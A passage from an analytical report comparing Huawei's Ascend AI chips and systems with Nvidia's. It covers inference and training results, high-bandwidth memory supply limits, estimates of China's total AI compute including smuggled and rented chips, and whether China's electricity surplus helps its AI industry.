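Even the largest of these sums is less than 3 percent of the price of the 231 chips. The power penalty is also much smaller for work that depends on memory than for work that depends on arithmetic, and recent model designs have shifted toward memory-dependent work.

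### Why models made of experts suit this design

In a mixture-of-experts model, most layers contain many sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. DeepSeek's R1 model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token, because the router picks eight experts out of 256. V4-Pro uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion. Such models need a lot of memory to hold all the experts but relatively little computation per token. CloudMatrix suits them well because it has 3.6 times the memory of an NVL72 but only 1.7 times the computing power.

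Using many chips also lets the experts work in parallel. DeepSeek spread R1 over 144 of Nvidia's H800 chips, with three experts on each. Zuo and colleagues used 160 of the 910C chips, which have two processors each, and put one expert on each of the 320 processors. This shortens the wait for each token because no processor has to run several experts in turn.

The drawback is communication, since in every such layer each token must be sent to its experts and the results sent back. The messages are small, about 7.5 kilobytes per token on the way out. When Zuo and colleagues timed the exchange across 256 processors, gathering the results took 149 microseconds on CloudMatrix and 360 on a cluster of H800s. But the H800 cluster used the slower network between servers, so the result does not show how CloudMatrix would compare with a Blackwell rack that keeps this traffic on its own fast links.

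The AI Training Platform Team of the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute reached a similar conclusion about expert traffic in *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), which describes the further training of V4-Pro on a CloudMatrix 384. Expert traffic took up only 7.6 percent of the chips' working time. Other communication took 45 percent, mostly to combine partial results from chips that share a layer and to pass data from one group of layers to the next. A fast network solves the problem of expert traffic, but other communication in a large model still keeps chips waiting.

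### What changes at 8,192 chips

Huawei has scheduled its next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, for the last quarter of 2026. It connects up to 8,192 chips of the Ascend 950 generation. CloudMatrix had already used every port on its central switches, and a non-blocking network for 8,192 chips would need far more switches and optics. Huawei has given up on full-speed links between all the chips and arranged them in a hierarchy. According to Epoch AI, a rack holds 64 chips, 16 racks form a pod of 1,024, and another layer of switches joins eight pods.

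Neighboring chips have short, fast connections. Data traveling between distant chips passes through several links that other chips also use, and any of them can become congested. Huawei advertises 1 TB/s per chip, more than double the speed of CloudMatrix, but that is how fast a chip can send data into the network. How fast the data arrives depends on traffic. Huawei has not published the figures needed to determine that speed, such as the total capacity between one half of the system and the other.

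An Nvidia Blackwell chip can send 0.9 TB/s to any other chip in its rack and 0.1 TB/s to chips outside it. Programmers for both systems have to keep the heaviest traffic local, but on the SuperPoD they have several boundaries to plan around.

Slower links between racks are manageable when running a model, because an operator serves many users with many copies of the model, and the copies hardly need to communicate. A copy that fits into one 64-chip rack doesn't use the slower links. A copy spread over 160 chips, as in Huawei's test, would need three racks, and its speed would depend on how well the software places the model's experts. Training is harder, because thousands of chips work on one model and regularly have to combine their results.

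Larger systems are also harder to build and keep running. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia had trouble manufacturing even its 72-chip rack, and that more switches and optical modules mean more frequent failures. It considers large systems the area where Huawei competes best, but finds too little evidence from real workloads to assume that they make up for the weaker chips.

### Running models on Ascend chips

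The evidence is much stronger for running finished models than for training them. Zuo and colleagues tested R1 on 256 of the chips in a CloudMatrix 384, with 96 processing prompts (prefill) and 160 generating answers (decode). They compared the results with published figures for Nvidia's H100 using SGLang, an open-source program for running models, and for Nvidia's H800 in DeepSeek's own service.

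| Tokens per second per chip | Ascend 910C | Nvidia H100 | Nvidia H800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill | 5,655 | 6,288 | 4,026 |
| Decode | 1,943 | 2,172 | 1,850 |

The 910C reached about 90 percent of the H100's speed in both stages, although its peak arithmetic speed is only about 76 percent of the H100's. The team had converted R1 to 8-bit whole numbers to make it run faster, and the converted model scored close to DeepSeek's official service on 16 standard tests.

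The main weakness of the comparison is that the H100 dates from 2022, and the Blackwell chips that Washington withholds are several times as fast. Huawei also tested its own product. The decode figures for both the 910C and the H100 assume that a technique for guessing the next token succeeds 70 percent of the time. The paper's headline prefill speed of 6,688 tokens per second also assumes that the work is spread perfectly evenly over the model's experts, which it was not in practice.

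DeepSeek has since supplied evidence from a live service. In October 2026 it published DeepInfer, the software it uses to run its models, with support for both Nvidia and Huawei chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek open-sources inference framework with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips* (2026). On December 1 it added the production code that runs its V4.1 Flash model on Ascend chips, as TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports. DeepSeek's operating figures for the Ascend 950DT appear in 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾推理代码* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site ifeng:

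- The average request contained about 98,000 tokens, and half of all users saw the first token of the answer within 277 milliseconds.
- Each answer then arrived at about 138 tokens per second, much faster than anyone reads.
- Each chip processed about 930,000 input tokens per second.
- At DeepSeek's off-peak prices, a chip earned about 118 yuan, or $17, per hour.

The input figure is so large because 97.2 percent of the tokens came from a cache, which stores earlier results for reuse when a user sends the same text again. Each chip computed only about 26,000 input tokens per second. *DeepSeek Open-Sources Production Inference Code for Huawei's Ascend 950* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the numbers cover just two hours on December 1. Flash is also DeepSeek's smaller line, and its V4 version uses 13 billion parameters per token, about a quarter as many as V4-Pro.

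These are company figures, but anyone with Ascend 950 chips can check them by downloading the code and running it. They show that a Chinese laboratory can serve many real users quickly on domestic chips, but not how many Nvidia chips would have done the same work.

The electricity subsidy is small compared with this revenue. At about 1.8 kW per chip, an hour of electricity costs about 13 cents at Horinger's assumed price, less than 1 percent of the $17 that the chip brings in. Halving the bill would save the operator less than 7 cents an hour per chip.

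### Training models on Ascend chips

In the best-known attempt to train on Huawei's Ascend chips, DeepSeek could not complete a training run for its R2 model, even with help from engineers Huawei sent, and went back to Nvidia, according to Epoch AI. This account comes from press reports based on unnamed sources, so the technical cause is uncertain. DeepSeek's next flagship, V4-Pro, made some use of Chinese chips, but TechRadar describes that use as more limited than in a later model from Meituan, a Chinese food delivery company.

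The Shenzhen institute's work shows how much depends on software. Its engineers continued training the finished V4-Pro model for operations research, the mathematics of problems such as scheduling and routing. With the publicly available recipe, the chips reached 11.7 percent of their peak speed. After the team changed how it divided the model among the chips and rewrote many of the low-level programs, the chips reached 34.2 percent. The same hardware did almost three times as much work, a larger gain than the 2.5-fold difference in power per FLOPS between CloudMatrix and the Nvidia rack.

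Meituan claims to have gone further with LongCat-2.0, a mixture-of-experts model released on June 30, 2026. It has 1.6 trillion parameters, about 48 billion of them active per token. The Next Web's *China's Meituan says its new AI model was trained on domestic chips* quotes the company as calling it the first model with more than a trillion parameters to complete both training and deployment on a domestic cluster of 50,000 chips. The model card, *LongCat-2.0*, reports that the model was trained on more than 35 trillion tokens of text, with no failures that forced the team to go back to an earlier version.

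Meituan has not named the chipmaker. *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs*, from xyzlabs, describes the common assumption that it used the Ascend 910C as an inference from technical details such as memory size, and notes that other reports give vaguer figures for the size of the cluster. The model scored 59.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a programming test, ahead of GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but behind Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, according to The Decoder's *Meituan's LongCat-2.0 shows China can train massive AI models without Nvidia*. Outsiders can test the model's performance, but they can't tell from the finished model which chips trained it, so the claim about the hardware, which is what matters here, depends on Meituan's own account.

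A rough calculation makes it plausible. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, so 48 billion active parameters and 35 trillion tokens require about 10²⁵ operations. If the chips were 910Cs and reached the 34 percent of peak speed that the Shenzhen team achieved, the run would have taken about 10 million chip-hours, or nine days on 50,000 chips. At the 12 percent reached with the standard recipe, it would have taken about 31 million chip-hours, or 26 days. Both figures fit the "millions of accelerator-hours" reported in the model card. Fifty thousand domestic chips are therefore easily enough for a model of this size. The calculation leaves out the experiments and failed attempts before a successful run, which often use more computing than the run itself.

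If Meituan's account is right, the R2 failure may have been due only to immature software in 2025, and it no longer shows that training a large model on Chinese chips is impossible.

### CANN and CUDA

Most AI programmers write in a general framework such as PyTorch. A layer of software underneath turns their instructions into operations on a particular chip, using small programs called kernels, each of which performs one type of operation. Nvidia's version is CUDA, and Huawei's is CANN, first released in 2018.

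Zuo and colleagues describe moving existing programs to CANN as almost effortless, which is hard to reconcile with the R2 story. Their measurements suggest one explanation, which is that CANN performs well on standard operations. It reached 77 to 83 percent of peak speed when multiplying large tables of 8-bit numbers. On the attention step, which relates the tokens of a text to one another, it used 65 percent of the chip's computing power, compared with 67 percent on Nvidia's H800.

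V4-Pro is less standard because it uses a new form of attention that looks at only part of the text. The Shenzhen team found that this attention took about a quarter of the chips' computing time while leaving the arithmetic units mostly idle. This is partly inherent to the operation, which fetches data in an irregular pattern. The software gap therefore seems widest where a model does something new. Frontier labs try new things all the time, so they are already designing new models while Huawei's engineers tune CANN for last year's.

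Epoch AI describes the argument that forcing Chinese laboratories to use Huawei's Ascend chips will close the gap with Nvidia. Nvidia's software became good partly because leading laboratories pushed its chips to their limits and found weak points, which Nvidia then fixed in its software and in later chips. DeepSeek has contributed to this. The investor Kai-Fu Lee said on a podcast that Nvidia's Jensen Huang had visited DeepSeek to ask its engineers about a data transfer bottleneck, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek直击核心，交出了国产芯片最需要的命脉* (2026). Export controls push more of this work onto Ascend, which benefits Huawei. Chinese laboratories also tend to publish their methods, so one team's improvements can help the others.

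The Shenzhen results and DeepSeek's code release are early signs that this is happening. AI may speed it up, since the Shenzhen team used an AI agent to rewrite some of its kernels. But Nvidia's programmers have such tools too, and Epoch AI still puts CANN years behind CUDA.

Besides lowering power bills, the electricity subsidy could improve the software for domestic chips. Because it goes only to data centers that use those chips, it gives companies a reason to have engineers work on CANN, and their improvements remain useful after the subsidy ends. The effect is probably modest, because the discount is small compared with the cost of the chips, and the controls and Beijing's pressure to buy domestic are much stronger reasons to switch.

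### How much performance the extra power buys

Electricity for the Meituan run would have cost about $1.2 million at Horinger's assumed price, if the chips were 910Cs running at 34 percent of their peak. With Blackwell chips running at the same percentage, it would have cost about $500,000. Even if the 910Cs ran at only 12 percent, the electricity would have cost about $3.5 million. No large technology company would abandon a flagship model over these amounts, even without a subsidy.

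But the power penalty is growing. With 8-bit numbers, the 950DT needs about four times as much power as Nvidia's B300 to do the same arithmetic, whereas CloudMatrix needed 2.5 times as much as the older Blackwell rack. For the same memory bandwidth, the 950DT needs about 1.7 times as much power as the B300. A full SuperPoD of 8,192 950DT chips would draw about 15 MW, while about 1,660 B300s could match its arithmetic on 3.6 MW. The extra electricity would cost about $7 million a year, compared with roughly $164 million for the SuperPoD's chips at Epoch's assumed price of $20,000 each.

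Extra power can therefore make up for inefficient chips at a tolerable cost, most easily when many users share the system and memory limits its speed. It works less well for training, which also depends on the network and the software. In either case the operator must first have enough chips, and cheaper electricity doesn't reduce the number needed. Matching the arithmetic speed of one Blackwell chip in the GB200 rack takes about three 910Cs, and matching one B300 takes about five 950DTs.

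## Does China have enough AI chips to use its electricity?

A discount on electricity helps only an operator who has chips to run. Nobody can observe how much computing power China would have bought without the controls, but Nvidia's earlier sales there allow a rough estimate. McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, reports that Nvidia earned 20 to 25 percent of its revenue in China before the controls. The same share of Nvidia's 2026 output would be about 5 million H100 equivalents (H100e).

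The other calculation starts from Chinese budgets. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent could together invest about $104 billion this year, according to China Money Network's *China’s Struggle to Reduce Dependency on Nvidia Amid AI Chip Shortage* (2026). That would buy 3.2 million H100e at the cost of Colossus 2, about $32,000 per H100e. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because some of the money goes to other things and other companies also buy chips. Without the controls, Chinese companies would probably have added between 3 and 6 million H100e in 2026.

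### Huawei's output in 2026

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025 and a reported 200,000 in 2024. Nvidia will produce about 5.9 million chips, and each is much more powerful. Epoch estimates that Huawei's output will have the computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, compared with 23 million for Nvidia's. Huawei's share is less than 4 percent, or 6 percent at the extremes of Epoch's confidence intervals.

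Epoch estimates the total from how much memory Huawei can get. The last column below converts Epoch's chip counts into H100e, counting a 910C as 0.76 and either version of the 950 as about 0.5.

| Chip | Source of its memory | Chips in 2026 | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower Chinese memory, not HBM | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpile of foreign HBM | 430,000 | 330,000 |
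| Ascend 950DT | HBM from the Chinese makers CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 870,000 |

The stockpile dates from late 2024, when Chinese companies bought about 13 million 16-gigabyte stacks of HBM before the American controls on HBM took effect. Epoch assumes that Huawei got 80 percent of them. It then subtracts what Huawei used for roughly 300,000 of the 910B chips and 610,000 of the 910C, allowing for a fifth of the chips to fail in packaging. The rest is enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. Smuggled HBM covered part of the 2025 production, which left enough of the stockpile for another 150,000.

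The smuggling figures are the weakest part of the estimate. Epoch infers them from unusual jumps in the revenue of two distributors of Samsung memory, which analysts attribute to sales to China, and calls the result speculative. The 950PR figure, which accounts for half of all the chips, comes from a press report about Huawei's plans. Epoch's total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million chips, but the match is not fully independent confirmation because both numbers partly reflect Huawei's plans.

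Chinese HBM accounts for only about 14 percent of the computing power in the table. Foreign HBM accounts for more than 40 percent, and most of that comes from a stockpile that Epoch expects to run out this year.

### Why memory is the limit

Huawei has had more processor dies than it could equip with high-bandwidth memory (HBM). McGuire reports that TSMC illicitly made nearly 3 million Ascend dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024. He cites a SemiAnalysis forecast that Huawei could make up to 1.5 million dies in 2025 but would finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips for lack of HBM. Epoch's figure of 800,000 chips for 2025 suggests that the forecast for finished chips was much too low, probably because Huawei had more foreign memory than SemiAnalysis assumed.

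HBM is hard to make because the manufacturer has to stack many thin memory dies and connect them vertically without ruining the stack. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, and the smaller XMC have only begun to produce it in quantity, and Epoch puts Chinese HBM two generations behind the best. Huawei advertises the 950DT with 96 or 144 gigabytes, but the 2026 chips probably carry 96 because CXMT can make eight-layer stacks more easily than twelve-layer ones.

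CXMT is expanding quickly. According to the SemiAnalysis figures that Epoch uses, it started about 5,000 silicon wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025, and SemiAnalysis expects 30,000 a month in 2026, 55,000 in 2027 and 100,000 in 2028. But turning a wafer into a finished AI chip takes about five months, and Epoch assumes that CXMT reaches each year's rate only at the end of that year. Accounting for both cuts Epoch's estimate of Huawei's 2026 output from Chinese HBM by three quarters.

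Huawei also has to share CXMT's HBM with Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba, which need it for their own chips. Epoch assumes that Huawei will get 75 percent of it in 2026 and 65 percent by 2028.

Huawei seems to have designed the 950PR to get around the memory shortage by using ordinary low-power memory, which CXMT could already make in large volumes in early 2026. The chip has as much memory as the 910C but half the bandwidth, which limits it mostly to processing prompts. Huawei could make more chips of this kind, although its published plans through 2029 show no sign of it. Epoch notes that such plans can change when memory is scarce enough, and that Nvidia is considering less memory for next year's flagship.

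### How the gap changes by 2028 and 2030

If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, its gap to Nvidia in total computing power would be nearly 200-fold in 2026. Epoch explains the gap as the product of two factors. The first is how much usable HBM each company gets, which depends on the number of wafers and the share of stacks that work. The second is how much computing power each company's chips have per gigabyte of HBM.

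| Nvidia's lead over Huawei, Chinese HBM only | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73× | 11× |
| Computing power per gigabyte | 2.7× | 9× |
| Total computing power | nearly 200× | about 100× |
| Memory bandwidth per gigabyte | 0.96× | 2.9× |
| Total memory bandwidth | 71× | 32× |

In 2026, almost all of the gap between Huawei and Nvidia comes from memory supply. By 2028, CXMT's expansion closes most of the memory supply gap, but Nvidia will sell chips with far more computing power per gigabyte of memory. Huawei would make around 1 million H100e from Chinese HBM that year, and Nvidia nearly 100 million. Huawei could add more processing power per gigabyte, but it would then need more wafers from SMIC, and wafer supply could become the bottleneck.

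The 2028 figures depend on chips that do not exist yet. Epoch assumes 256 gigabytes of memory for Nvidia's Rubin Ultra, although reports have ranged from 192 gigabytes to a terabyte. Huawei has also raised its targets since Epoch built its model, which assumes that performance doubles with each generation. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), which Epoch published after Huawei's September announcement, gives the new target as a sevenfold gain over two generations. Somala and Bye still thought it almost certain that Huawei would not catch up by 2030. Even if Huawei's 2028 chips had twice the computing power per gigabyte that Epoch assumes, the gap would still be about 50-fold.

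Huawei does better when measured by memory bandwidth. In 2026, its Ascend chips have slightly more bandwidth per gigabyte than Nvidia's chips, so the entire 71-fold gap comes from the quantity of memory. In 2028, Huawei's chips would still supply only about 3 percent as much bandwidth as Nvidia's. These figures also exclude chips that use foreign or slower memory. With all 1.5 million Ascend chips included, Huawei's 2026 output has roughly 5 to 6 percent of the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's.

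Epoch's most optimistic scenario for 2030 assumes that Chinese companies start 2 million memory wafers a month, 30 percent of them for HBM. That would be 18 times their HBM capacity at the end of 2026. Huawei could then make 12 to 18 million H100e a year. This is more than Chinese companies would have bought in 2026 without the controls, but only 12 to 18 percent of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028. Epoch calls the calculation rough, partly because Huawei has not published specifications for its 2030 chip.

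Smuggling more memory would still leave Huawei far behind Nvidia. To get ten times as much HBM as its Chinese suppliers could provide in 2028, Huawei would have to spend over $40 billion on smuggled memory, which Epoch considers implausible. Even then, its output would be about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

### Lower and higher estimates

McGuire, writing a year earlier, projected Huawei's chip production from public reports of its capacity, without modeling memory. In his median case, Huawei makes 1 million chips in 2026 and 2 million in 2027. In his aggressive case, it makes twice as many each year. Huawei's computing output would be less than 3 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 in the median case and about 4 percent in the aggressive case, falling to 1 and 2 percent, respectively, in 2027.

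Epoch's chip count for 2026 is halfway between the two cases. Its count for 2025 equals McGuire's aggressive figure, which was twice the highest public estimate at the time. The US Commerce Department had expected only 200,000 Chinese AI chips that year. American forecasts have tended to underestimate Huawei's volumes. But the percentages barely change, because Huawei's extra chips are weak and Nvidia's output is also growing. McGuire calculates that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production would leave it below half of Nvidia's computing output in 2027.

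China Money Network, summarizing press reports, gives a more optimistic count of 3.5 million Chinese AI chips in 2026, about a million of them from factories abroad. That is 2 million more than Epoch's figure, mostly because it includes all Chinese designers. What those chips add depends on how powerful they are. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published earlier in 2026, counts what each company had shipped by then:

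| Company | Chips shipped | H100e | H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 1,250,000 | 701,000 | 0.56 |
| Alibaba | 470,000 | 70,500 | 0.15 |
| Baidu | 200,000 | 25,800 | 0.13 |
| Cambricon | 170,000 | 44,000 | 0.26 |
| Hygon | 160,000 | 26,600 | 0.17 |
| Enflame, Iluvatar, Moore Threads, MetaX and Biren | 195,000 | 36,700 | 0.19 |

Huawei's competitors had together shipped almost as many chips as Huawei, but those chips provided less than a quarter of China's domestic computing power. If they shipped another 2 million chips in 2026 with the same average power, they would add 0.3 to 0.5 million H100e. That would bring China's output to 1.1 to 1.4 million H100e, or 5 to 6 percent of Nvidia's. If all 2 million chips were as powerful as an Ascend 950, China's output would reach about 8 percent of Nvidia's.

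Newer designs may well be better than the old average. Alibaba has launched the Zhenwu V900, which it calls China's most advanced chip, and in July Moore Threads and Hygon projected surging sales (Cao, *Chinese Nvidia alternatives project massive sales as AI chip demand surges*, 2026). But these companies compete with Huawei for CXMT's memory, so they mostly change which company gets it. The million chips from factories abroad are also at risk, because the American rule of November 2026 tightened Chinese designers' access to foreign chip factories (Rhodium Group, *Recursive Self-Denial*, 2026).

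Huawei made a more confident claim in February, saying that its Ascend chips had overtaken Nvidia's in sales in China, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). The claim is about shares of a market that Nvidia can barely enter, and it is compatible with Epoch's numbers.

### Nvidia chips inside China

China also gets computing power from foreign chips. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies had legally bought foreign chips equivalent to about 460,000 H100s, with a 90 percent range of 395,000 to 570,000. About 1.5 million H20s made up nearly half of that total.

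The H200 could add much more. An H200 counts as one H100e, so if the 879,000 chips licensed for China were all H200s, they would equal Huawei's whole output for 2026. McGuire calculated that 3 million H200s would give China more computing power in one year than it could make until 2028 or 2029. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, objected to such sales because Huawei planned no chip as good as the H200 before the last quarter of 2027. Huawei has since moved its next training chip, the Ascend 960DT, forward by three quarters to early 2027, but still needs HBM to make it in quantity.

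Few of the licensed chips have reached Chinese data centers. Beijing is reportedly holding up 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, equal to about two thirds of Huawei's yearly output. That count may be too high, since the $2.4 billion that Nvidia earned from such chips in its latest quarter would pay for only about 90,000. Still, some of China's chip shortage is its own choice, and Beijing could reduce it faster by approving imports than by subsidizing electricity.

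Chinese companies also buy Nvidia's workstation chips, which are sold for professional graphics but also suit simpler AI work. According to China Money Network, they have ordered more than 2 million units of the upcoming RTX Pro 5500 for delivery after 2026. Epoch compares the existing RTX Pro 6000, from the same family, with the 950PR. If the new chip were about as powerful, 2 million units would add a million H100e, but Chinese regulators are examining whether companies need them.

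Smuggled chips are much harder to count. ChinaTalk's median estimate is 452,000 H100e for 2024 and 2025 combined, with a range from 193,500 to 1.3 million. The estimate comes from a simulation that draws thousands of random combinations of plausible inputs, and it is sensitive to new information. News of one alleged $2.6 billion smuggling scheme raised the median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

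Later estimates are higher. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), a SemiAnalysis article from December 2026, reported that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. That would be about 1.2 million H100e if the chips were as efficient as H200s, which need 1.3 kW each, or nearly 1.8 million if they were as efficient as the Blackwell chips in Colossus 2.

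Part of Nanos and colleagues' evidence is public. China's customs office records where a server originally came from, while Taiwan's records its first destination. China reports 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending to China, and the difference passes through other countries. This gap proves little by itself, because the trade category includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China. But servers that arrived through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, a price that only AI servers reach. Nanos and colleagues find at least $11 billion of this trade in 2026. If each server cost $400,000 and held eight Blackwell chips, that would be about 550,000 H100e in a year, almost two thirds of Huawei's output.

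### Computing rented abroad

News reports in the autumn of 2026 put the computing that Chinese companies rent abroad at 1 million H100e in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. These reports don't independently support the numbers, because they all trace back to a single report that IFP published in October. ServerNews took the numbers from the South China Morning Post, and a Korean news story, *中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존"...통제 시 큰 타격 예상* (정, 2026), cites IFP through the Wall Street Journal.

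ChinaTalk's own estimate adds up known projects, above all a cluster that Oracle built for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia, and scales up the total to allow for undiscovered ones. Its median is also about 1 million H100e, with a range from 600,000 to 1.8 million. China Money Network reports that Tencent has agreed to lease 100,000 chips from Oracle in Southeast Asia. If they are Nvidia's B300, that one contract would provide about 250,000 H100e, three times as much as Huawei's data center at Horinger.

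According to the ChinaTalk article, this computing is unlikely to be useful for large training runs, because data takes longer to travel between China and the data centers. But *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, an article in the Chinese business magazine Caijing, cites several people in the data center industry who said that many Chinese companies train their models abroad and run them at home. That makes sense technically, since the chips in a training run mostly exchange data with each other, not with China. Electricity subsidies in Gansu or Inner Mongolia don't affect this part of China's computing, because the rented chips run on Malaysian or Thai power.

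IFP's forecast of 2.8 million assumes that trends from before the November rule on remote access will continue, and they almost certainly won't. Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, Nanos and colleagues report. Data center operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips, and banks have put loans on hold. Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, expects to go more than a year between major releases, up from six months, if it loses access to computing abroad, according to 정. Chinese companies may keep some of their rented capacity through licenses, or through data centers in the United States, which they could still rent when Nanos and colleagues wrote.

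### China's total

The most recent estimate of China's total is IFP's 4.6 million H100e at the end of 2026, of which about 24 percent is rented abroad and 22 percent is smuggled.

ChinaTalk estimated 2.8 million H100e, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, for chips acquired mostly by the end of 2025. Adding to this 1.1 to 1.4 million H100e of Chinese chips made in 2026 and about 550,000 from smuggling gives 4.5 to 4.8 million. The two estimates therefore agree reasonably well, though partly by luck, since the smuggling figure could easily be off by half.

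Two other estimates support the order of magnitude. A companion ChinaTalk article estimated how much computing China's AI companies would need for the models they train and run, and also reached about 2.8 million, though its author admits to a good deal of guesswork. An official speech, cited in a reader's comment on ChinaTalk's first article, put China's AI computing at 1.59 million petaFLOPS at the end of 2025. If that figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, as Chinese statistics usually are, it equals about 1.6 million H100e, close to the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk estimates inside the country.

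On these figures, China added about 1.8 million H100e in 2026 from all sources, or 30 to 60 percent of the 3 to 6 million it might have bought without the controls. The controls therefore still reduce how much compute China gets, and much of what it has comes from evading them or renting compute to get around them.

In Rhodium Group's scenarios, the American lead in installed computing would double from 6 times to 12 times in 2027 if Washington closed off remote access and smuggling and withdrew the H200 licenses. After that, Chinese production matters most. By 2030 the gap would be 17 times if Chinese chipmaking expanded slowly and 5 times if it expanded well.

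*Securing the AGI Laurel*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, projects 14.3 million AI chips in the United States and 4.6 million in China, counted as individual chips, not H100e. It argues that national totals are the wrong measure because China needs only enough computing in one place for one laboratory to match the leading American models. This is a fair objection to using totals to measure capability, but it does not change the answer to whether China has enough chips to use its electricity. A company that concentrates chips at one site also has to take them from other users.

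### What a power discount can still do

If Huawei's 1.5 million chips for 2026 all went into data centers, they would need about 2.6 GW of IT power. That is nine times the 286 MW that Cottier and Bye found at Horinger, and two and a half times that of the largest AI data center in the United States. China can supply this much power without any subsidy, because the number of chips limits its AI computing.

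Chinese buyers want more AI chips than they can get. China Money Network puts Chinese demand in 2026 at more than 5 million chips and supply at 3.5 million. Huawei has put off selling its AI chips abroad because demand at home exceeds supply (Shilov, 2026). Under these conditions, an electricity discount can raise the price of chips or change who gets them, but it does not increase the supply of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) they need.

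Over several years, the discount could have some effect on supply by letting Huawei pay more for memory. Half-price power saves the owner of a 950DT $2,800 over five years, which is small compared with the price of the chip but large compared with the price of its memory. At $15 per gigabyte, Epoch's low estimate of the price of smuggled HBM, 96 gigabytes cost about $1,440. If Huawei raised the chip's price by the full $2,800 and passed it all on to CXMT, it could pay almost three times as much for the memory.

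CXMT uses only about 9 percent of its memory wafers for HBM in 2026, and it can sell the rest as ordinary memory, which is also scarce. A higher HBM price would encourage it to shift more wafers to HBM and build more capacity. But the companies in between would keep part of the money, and CXMT also needs better yields and specialized equipment, some of which is under US export controls. The discount would add a little to an expansion that CXMT is already pursuing for other reasons.

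The subsidy could matter more by protecting future demand for Chinese chips. A memory maker building a factory today will need buyers in 2029, and the main threat to those buyers' demand for Chinese chips is a decision by Washington and Beijing to let in large numbers of H200s. Because the discount excludes data centers that run on foreign chips, it would keep some of that demand for Huawei and its suppliers. It also makes chips like the 950PR easier to sell. These chips use more power for the same work but need no HBM, and they are the only kind of AI chip whose output China can raise without waiting for CXMT's new production lines.

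## How far does China's electricity surplus help its AI industry?

Chip supply limits Chinese AI computing today, so spare electricity should add little. However, several leaders of the American AI industry expect the United States to run short of power, and they think China will then pull ahead because it can power as many machines as it wants.

### The "electron gap"

Tian and Wen (2026) report in *China's electricity advantage in the AI race* that China generated 10.6 trillion kWh of electricity in 2025, about a third of the world's output and 2.4 times as much as the United States. That year, China added more than three times France's total generating capacity. Its five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 calls for another 1,500 GW of capacity, more than the European Union has, and two thirds of that should come from renewables.

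American electricity demand, by contrast, grew by less than 1 percent a year for two decades. The AI developer Anthropic estimated in 2025 that the American AI sector would need at least 50 GW by 2028 and argued that the country's energy system was not equipped for such growth. According to the International Energy Agency, new transmission lines in advanced economies take four to eight years to build, and the wait for critical grid components has doubled in three years. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* calls electricity the "most acutely binding constraint" on expanding American computing.

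OpenAI calls China's electricity advantage over the United States the "electron gap" and warns that the United States cannot keep its lead in AI if the gap persists. Elon Musk, whose company xAI builds some of the largest American data centers, predicts that China will "far exceed the rest of the world" in computing power, partly because of its electricity. In November 2025 Nvidia's Jensen Huang said that China was going to win the AI race, partly because it has easier access to energy. Nolan (2025), in *Is China about to win the AI race?*, notes that Huang soon retreated to calling China "nanoseconds behind America". All three have something to gain from the argument, since OpenAI and Musk want faster approval for power plants and Huang wants to sell more chips in China.

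After touring China's AI hubs in 2025, the technology analyst Rui Ma wrote that "people treated energy availability as a given" (Roytburg, 2025, *AI experts return from China stunned*).

Xie (2026) argues in *US-China AI war boils down to a contest over electricity* that AI models are becoming interchangeable, so the contest comes down to the price of the service, which depends on electricity. But the electricity for a million tokens costs less than two cents, too little to decide the contest. The argument about availability is stronger, because a company that cannot get a grid connection cannot run its chips at any price.

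So far, a country's electricity output has been a poor guide to how much AI computing power it has. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, about 72 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself. The electron gap argument therefore depends on a forecast that American growth will stall.

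### Are power shortages delaying American data centers?

Morgan Stanley expects American data centers to need 97 GW by 2028 and supply to fall 70 GW short, according to *美国人工智能建设遭遇电力瓶颈* (2026), a report from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. Gas turbines, fuel cells and nuclear power at the data centers would reduce the shortfall to 33 GW.

A shortage of power already affects some companies. Microsoft disclosed in 2025 that it had AI chips "sitting in inventory" because it could not find the power to run them. In September 2026 Oracle sent a force majeure notice to the developer of a large data center in New Mexico, after regulators blocked a permit for the pipeline that was to supply the site with gas. Oracle will delay its payments if the site does not open on time in 2028.

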